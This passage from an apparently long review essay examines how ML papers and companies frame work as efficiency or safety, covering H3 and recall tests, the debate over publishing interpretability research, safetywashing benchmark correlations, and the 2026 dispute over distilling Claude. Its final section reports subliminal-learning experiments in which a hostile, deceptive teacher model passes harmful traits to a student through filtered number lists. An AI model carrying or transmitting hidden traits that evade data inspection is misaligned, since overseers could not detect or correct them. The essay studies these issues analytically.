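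Researchers still use recall tests to develop such layers. *MDN* (2026) tests its new layer on MQAR first, and describes KDA, the layer in Kimi Linear, as "specifically optimized for associative recall". *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) uses sequences with up to 1,024 pairs to choose between two designs. On the longest sequences, one design recalled 57% of the values, while the other recalled 34% with about four times as much memory. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), ordinary attention solved every version of the task, while the linear variants differed mainly in how quickly they learned it.

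H3's main contribution to these models was therefore a way of testing. Few people would now build its fixed layer, and the Gated State Spaces paper had already tried hybrids with attention. The test itself came only partly from interpretability research, since engineers had used associative recall to study neural networks since at least 2014.

### The dispute over publishing

Some safety researchers saw H3 as a warning that publishing interpretability research could speed up AI development more than it improves safety, since a better understanding of models may also help people build more powerful ones. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes this worry as mostly theoretical until H3 provided "a real world example". Its author doubted that H3 or Hyena would bring powerful AI much closer, and thought such architectures were unlikely to become the state of the art.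 But the example led the author to take the risks of publishing more seriously and to suggest studying how military researchers share results without making them public.

H3 had already helped prompt a discussion between Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who weighed the benefits of publishing against the harms. Publishing attracts researchers, lets others check and extend results, and may draw people away from work that only makes models more capable. But better understanding also makes a system easier to improve, and many more people work on capabilities than on safety. They found no general answer, but recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work to a few trusted people first.

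They also warned against taking too much comfort from the lack of harm so far. Interpretability may have done little for capabilities because it isn't yet good enough to do much for anyone. If so, the risk will grow along with the benefit to safety.

Much of the disagreement is about who gains more from a shared discovery. One commenter on the case study argued that capabilities research will usually gain more, because it is easier and has more people working on it, and so wanted interpretability researchers to concentrate on questions specific to safety, such as what values a model has. Another replied that if there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more adds little, whereas a single workable method could be hugely valuable in a field that has none. This is a good objection, although it assumes that interpretability research will eventually provide such a method. The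 second commenter also argued against a narrow focus, because broad research is more likely to help with problems that nobody has noticed yet.

The most direct reply to the case study, apparently by Chan, was that H3 should hardly change anyone's mind. Other engineers had credited interpretability work, but as far as Chan knew, none of their advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Chan cited the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs that rely on human insight. But Chan conceded that, because so few advances last, each failure is weak evidence about the next attempt, and a single success could have a very large effect.

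In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputes the claim that interpretability has not improved models. Potts, who also co-wrote the study in which H3 failed the harder recall test, says the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, such as Based and H3. He also rejects the appeal to the Bitter Lesson, because careful analysis can lead to designs that scale better. His example is new ways to encode word positions, which helped models handle much longer texts. Yet he finds no comparable success for interpretability in safety, which is a difficulty for anyone who defends publication on safety grounds.

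Chan's reply still holds in the narrow sense that nobody has publicly traced an improvement in one of the strongest models to the work on induction heads. This is weak evidence that no such improvement exists, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the full designs of their best models. The reply is also less reassuring now that companies release large models with linear-attention and state-space layers, whose designers rely on recall tests.

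The gated attention in the Qwen3-Next models might be an exception, if earlier studies of attention heads that do nothing count as interpretability. But the researchers who linked gates to such heads wanted to quantize models, not to make them safer.

### Evidence from citations

One example can't show how often engineers use interpretability findings. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied the question more broadly in natural language processing, the field that studies language software. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from those published at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. They also surveyed 138 people in the field and sorted 556 influential or influenced papers by topic and contribution. They defined interpretability broadly, including any work meant to deepen understanding of how language systems behave.

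Interpretability papers received more citations from outside their area than from inside it, and papers on efficient methods were among those that cited them most often. Of the survey respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Those who worked on it rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Respondents considered it least important for engineering large language models, the area closest to H3.

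Mosbach and colleagues then examined 456 papers that drew heavily on the ten most cited interpretability papers. More than a third of those from outside interpretability proposed new methods, which is good evidence that the field sometimes leads to practical work. But of the 50 most cited papers from outside interpretability, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that such influential work cites interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. That may be slightly too strong, because the other 22 did draw heavily on at least one interpretability paper.

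The study used an automatic label from the database Semantic Scholar to judge whether one paper draws heavily on another. Its starting collection also left out the main machine-learning conferences, company research blogs and forums such as LessWrong. Anthropic published its work on induction heads on its own website, so the study could easily miss influence of the kind that H3 acknowledges.

Even a complete record of influence would not show that the borrowing was necessary. A paper may cite an idea because it shaped the work, as background, or to explain a choice that the researchers would have made anyway. Showing that H3 needed the research on induction heads would require knowing what its designers would have done without it. They already had associative recall as a test, and they based the layer on linear attention. They also knew that state-space models did worse than attention on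 language, so they might well have tested copying eventually.

Some evidence suggests that the borrowing at least saved time. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, Gated State Spaces, an earlier 2022 attempt to adapt state-space models to language, improved on S4D's perplexity by only 0.9 points, while H3 improved on it by 3.9. The tests seem to have helped H3's designers find a real weakness, although the two teams differed in other ways too. Citations can understate how much one field has borrowed from the other. An engineer who tests a new layer on MQAR today may cite only *Zoology*, without mentioning the two-layer transformers in which Anthropic's researchers first described induction heads.

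## What authors and companies gain from each framing

Authors can present the same method as a way to save money or as a way to make models safer, and the two descriptions appeal to different reviewers, funders and customers. Outsiders can often document what a field rewards or what a company stands to earn, but rarely why someone chose one description over the other.

### What influential papers value

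In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked, sentence by sentence, every property presented as desirable. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, and added new values as they found them. They also rated how well each paper explained its connection to a social need, and whether it discussed possible harm.

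Performance appeared as a value in 96 of the 100 papers and efficiency in 84. Only 15 included an attempt to explain how the work would meet a social need, and 68 mentioned no such need. One paper discussed possible negative effects, another mentioned them without discussion, and the other 98 did not mention them.

The efficiency figure covers more than savings in compute, memory or time. The longer online version, first posted in 2021, lists eight labels that Birhane and colleagues merged into "efficiency", including needing less data and fewer labelled examples. One approving sentence was enough for a paper to count. Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15% valued needing few resources. Many presented efficiency as a way to handle larger models or datasets with the same resources.

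The figure for harm covers papers that don't discuss the damage their own work might do, which could include papers about stopping attacks. The sample did contain work on adversarial robustness and on detecting machine-written fake news. So the study shows that influential authors rarely discussed harm, but not how often they used safety to justify their work.

Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained (0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but substantially on the discussion of harm (0.79). The percentages for individual values are therefore less certain than the finding that the papers almost never discuss harm.

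The study has no comparison group of rarely cited papers, so it can't show that praising efficiency leads to more citations. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach to abstracts from several fields, but leaves the link between values, citations and funding to future work.

Companies' growing presence is better documented. Between the two periods, the share of these papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55%. The share with either a company author or corporate funding rose from 45% to 79%. Birhane and colleagues argue that the field's values help to concentrate power in large companies. Cheaper computation benefits companies, but it also benefits a student with one graphics card, and the counts can't show which of them the research was meant to help.

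### Two meanings of safetywashing

Critics of the field use the word "safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing", in two senses. In the first, a company or researcher gains a reputation for safety from work that does little to make models safer. Some people who use the word this way take it to imply bad faith, while others reply that money and status can bias sincere people without their noticing. A paper would look much the same in either case, so reading it can't settle the disagreement.

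A benchmark presented as a test of safety may mostly track general ability, so a developer can report progress on safety just by training a larger model. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead, and researchers can test whether a benchmark has this problem.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did so with 26 chat models. They first gave each model a single ability score, based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the results so that every test had an average of 0 and the same spread, then calculated

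ability of model i = Σ B_ij × v_j

where B_ij is the model's rescaled result on test j and v_j is that test's weight. A standard technique, principal component analysis, picks the weights that make the models' scores differ as much as possible. With two tests that tend to rise together, both weights are 0.71, so a model with results of 1.2 and 0.8 scores 0.71 × 2.0, or about 1.4. For the chat models, this one number captured 71% of the variation across all 12 tests.

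They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. Ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them at that level is no more distinct from them than they are from each other.

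The table gives part of the results. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
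| AdvGLUE | Copes with deliberately altered text | 65.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists an automated jailbreak | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

QuALITY is in the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with ability. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. That threshold is sensible with 26 models, because chance alone could produce a correlation of up to about 39%. The result for GCG is therefore compatible with no relation to ability.

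More capable models were better at recognizing moral considerations but also more likely to flatter the user. The choice of formula also affected the results. The Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. The correlation was only 20.1% for a measure that leaves out the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy.

Ren and colleagues regard WMDP as safe from safetywashing because more capable models score worse on it. But a developer can still improve the score by damaging the model, just as some unlearning methods removed text by ruining the model's other abilities. So WMDP should be paired with a test of general knowledge, and Jin and colleagues reported one when they deleted experts from Qwen.

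### When a safety test can track ability

A benchmark can track general ability and still measure safety. A model that understands a request better may be less likely to cause an accident, and that would be a real improvement even if more capable models tend to share it. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should work on problems that won't shrink as models improve.

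This reply assumes that the pattern will continue and that ability causes it. Companies that can afford larger models may also spend more on safety training, so some of the improvement may come from that training. Training methods have also changed since 2024, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as methods change.

The correlations also compare different models, whereas many safety studies change one model and test it again. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score can be a fair way to compare two methods on a single model, even though it is misleading across models, but they doubt that researchers will stick to such limits once a benchmark becomes popular. For compression, the relevant comparison is within one model. Kadadekar's finding that phi-2 refused less after quantization doesn't depend on whether larger models refuse more.

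Researchers can label benchmarks loosely. Ren and colleagues treat MT-Bench as a test of alignment, meaning how well a model follows people's intentions. Chen and colleagues treat it as a test of quality, which fits the correlation better, and used it to show that a quantized Llama model had kept its quality while losing refusals.

Ren and colleagues also suggest why safetywashing happens. Reviewers may assume that work from a safety team is safety work, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. These explanations are plausible, but the paper has no data on them. It does document a case of misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes one set of questions only for comparison, and scores on that set have a 76.8% correlation with ability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on that set as a safety measure. It may have done so for publicity or by honest mistake.

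Ren and colleagues end their paper by calling alignment theory, which reasons from imagined risks to research problems, "counterproductive". The correlations don't support such a broad verdict. They show that verbal arguments poorly predict which benchmarks track ability, but one co-author wrote the arguments on both sides, and nobody tested how well theorists would have predicted the results. The team also has a stake in the subject because its members helped create several of the benchmarks, including WMDP and MACHIAVELLI, which did well, but also ETHICS, which did badly.

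### How papers describe themselves

Titles and abstracts have to attract readers and satisfy reviewers, so authors tend to put their boldest claims there. Hasan and colleagues called their paper *Pruning for Protection*, although the version that refused most often had lost only about 6% of its weights, and one of the three models hardly benefited. Herbst and colleagues predicted that future mixture-of-experts models might be "inherently transparent by design", based on tests that probably favoured such models.

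Efficiency researchers can claim safety relevance by adding a sentence of motivation or one more benchmark, but testing the claim properly takes more work. For example, when Gururangan and colleagues suggested switching off experts that had learned from unwanted text, they had to train comparison models to find out how much of that text's influence this removed.

Safety researchers have a different reason to mention savings. A developer has to pay for a safeguard and may get little in return, so a cheap one is more likely to be adopted. Roland and colleagues advertise GRAM's saving over training separate models, and Tan and colleagues report how quickly Q-realign runs. Shilov and colleagues had no saving to report, but could say that their method needed only a little more compute. The size of a saving depends on what a method is compared with, which authors choose themselves.

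Impact statements are meant to make authors consider harm as well as benefit. NeurIPS began requiring them in 2020, just after the period that Birhane and colleagues studied. Authors can meet such requirements without thinking. The 2024 ICML template supplied a sentence they could use, which mentions many possible consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a more demanding questionnaire for papers that claim to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Supporters argued that it would force authors to make claims specific enough to criticize. Sceptics replied that authors can find some remote connection to safety for almost any paper, so a form would lead them to write more about safety without improving it.

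Limitations are often more informative, especially when they weaken the authors' own case. Gao and colleagues state plainly how much more compute their weight-sparse models need than dense ones. Jin and colleagues report that fine-tuning restored much more hazardous knowledge when they deleted the new experts first instead of afterwards. Readers have good reason to believe such admissions because they make the authors look worse. But admitting one weakness can also lead readers to trust the rest of a paper, and authors still choose which weaknesses to test.

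Interpretability researchers sometimes have a reason to play down a finding's efficiency benefits rather than claim them alongside its safety benefits. After H3, some people argued that publishing could speed up AI development, and an author who worries about this might prefer not to advertise that a finding would help engineers.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Financial interests are easier to see in the dispute between companies over distillation. A company can train its model on a rival model's answers to many questions, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Some describe this as an ordinary efficiency method, others as a breach of contract or a threat to national security.

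Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly wanted help with coding, reasoning and using software tools. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, account data and reports from partners, which outsiders can't check.

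Anthropic's safety argument was that US companies build protections against uses such as making biological weapons, and a copied model is "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Its security argument was that foreign governments could use the copied abilities for surveillance or cyberattacks, and anyone could use them if the copier released the model openly. Anthropic also defended US limits on selling advanced chips to China. It argued that Chinese companies' rapid progress did not show that the limits had failed, because much of that progress came from American models, and copying on this scale itself requires advanced chips.

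The third argument is the least straightforward. Distillation saves compute, so by itself it eases a chip shortage. Just Security cites estimates that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. It also cites a Brookings Institution suggestion that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies come so close to American ones with so much less compute. Yet chips still matter. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Neither source shows how much of any model's ability came from distillation.

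Anthropic has a clear commercial interest, since it competes with these companies and its terms and regional restrictions forbid what they are accused of. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that by July Anthropic was calling for tighter chip controls because of distillation. Fudan University (2026) notes in a policy memo that Anthropic had raised the dispute to a matter of national security and that OpenAI took a similar line. In a threat report that September, Anthropic (2026) listed distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside biological misuse and cyber operations. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence for the safety argument, though it doesn't make the argument false.

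US security agencies stressed a different harm. A joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation (2026) accuses six named Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Its summary is about proprietary abilities and American technological leadership, and does not argue that the copies are less safe. The agencies' recommendations include subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. Customers wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing it.

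Some details in this advisory cannot be right. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used these two for later models.

The agencies also challenge DeepSeek's famous figure of about $5.6 million for training its V3 model. They call it misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained from American models. DeepSeek's report had limited the figure to the final training run, but many people repeated it as the price of a leading model. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 emphasized the model's very sparse routing, while the agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Both the routing and the data could have helped, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and their American rivals each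 gain more from crediting their own engineering.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and that calling it an attack is a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Fortune (2026) also described the dispute as part of a debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins.

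Anthropic had already agreed that distillation is legitimate and that leading companies routinely use it on their own models. The ministry's reply does not address Anthropic's complaint, which is about permission and fraudulent accounts. But permission has little to do with safety. A company that paid for every answer, with the developer's approval, could still release a copy without safeguards. If unsafe copies are the main worry, the focus should be on how the copier trains, tests and releases its model.

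### What it costs to stop the copying

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data that copiers collected by about 90% to 99%. 许 (2026) describes these defences in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Copiers most want the reasoning that Claude writes before its answer. Anthropic's classifiers block attempts to extract this reasoning, and new accounts can no longer edit Claude's earlier messages. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and must pay for blocked requests.

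Anthropic acknowledged that these measures inconvenience some legitimate developers. It also said that it had turned away meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens, and that doing nothing is easier for a company because copiers are paying customers. This is unusually direct testimony that a safeguard can cost its developer money, but it doesn't prove that safety was the motive, since refusing to sell to someone building a competing product can also be good business.

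The US government had acted more slowly than its language might suggest. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article from mid-October, found that the government had not put the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation, and that the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on it.

### Whether safeguards pass to the copy

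Anthropic's February statement offers no test of its claim that copies lose their safeguards. By October, the company was making a more factual claim, that developers had released such models without "proportionally robust safeguards". That could be true even if distillation was not the cause, because a developer may have done little safety work.

Training on a model's answers probably can't copy safeguards that sit outside the model, such as filters that check users' requests and teams that close suspicious accounts. Refusals are part of the answers, so whether they are copied depends on what the copier asks. A copier who collects only answers about code will see few refusals, but one who also asks harmful questions could train a student model to refuse as the teacher does. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek even had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions,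 probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

许 reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with 71.8% when Anthropic replaced the reasoning with summaries. Hiding the reasoning therefore limits what the student model learns, but it still seems to gain abilities from the summaries. The article does not give the student's score before this training, so it is unclear how much it learned from Claude.

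Researchers could test the safety claim directly by training three copies of one base model: one on a rival model's coding answers, one on a mixture that included refusals, and one on coding examples written without the rival model. They could then compare the copies' dangerous abilities and refusal rates. If the first and third copies refused equally often, the choice of training data would explain the missing safeguards, and distillation would add only the dangerous abilities. That would still be a safety problem, but a different one from losing protections that the rival model had.

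### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student model can also pick up behaviour that is not visible in its training examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the plain lists of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on them. The student chose the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, compared with 12% before training.

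Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers took a teacher that had become hostile and deceptive after training on insecure computer code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of a set of innocent questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Inspecting or filtering the data is therefore not enough to make distillation safe.

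The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and the mathematics suggests why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ_T. Its outputs change by about JΔ_T, where J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards those outputs, using squared error, its weights change by

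Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ_T

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A negative product would mean the student had moved away from the teacher. The product can't be negative, whatever the training inputs are about, so even lists of numbers can move the student towards a teacher that loves owls. The argument covers only one small step from a shared starting point. With different starting weights, matching the same outputs can require quite different changes.

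This limits how relevant subliminal learning is to the dispute between companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot train their own base models, so those models are unlikely to inherit hidden traits from Claude this way, whether good or bad. The companies can still copy anything visible in Claude's answers.

The risk is greater when a company trains a model on outputs from another version of the same model. For example, an engineer who prunes a network and retrains it on the original's answers keeps many of the original's weights. If the original had a hidden fault, the smaller model could still have it, even if the training examples were clean.
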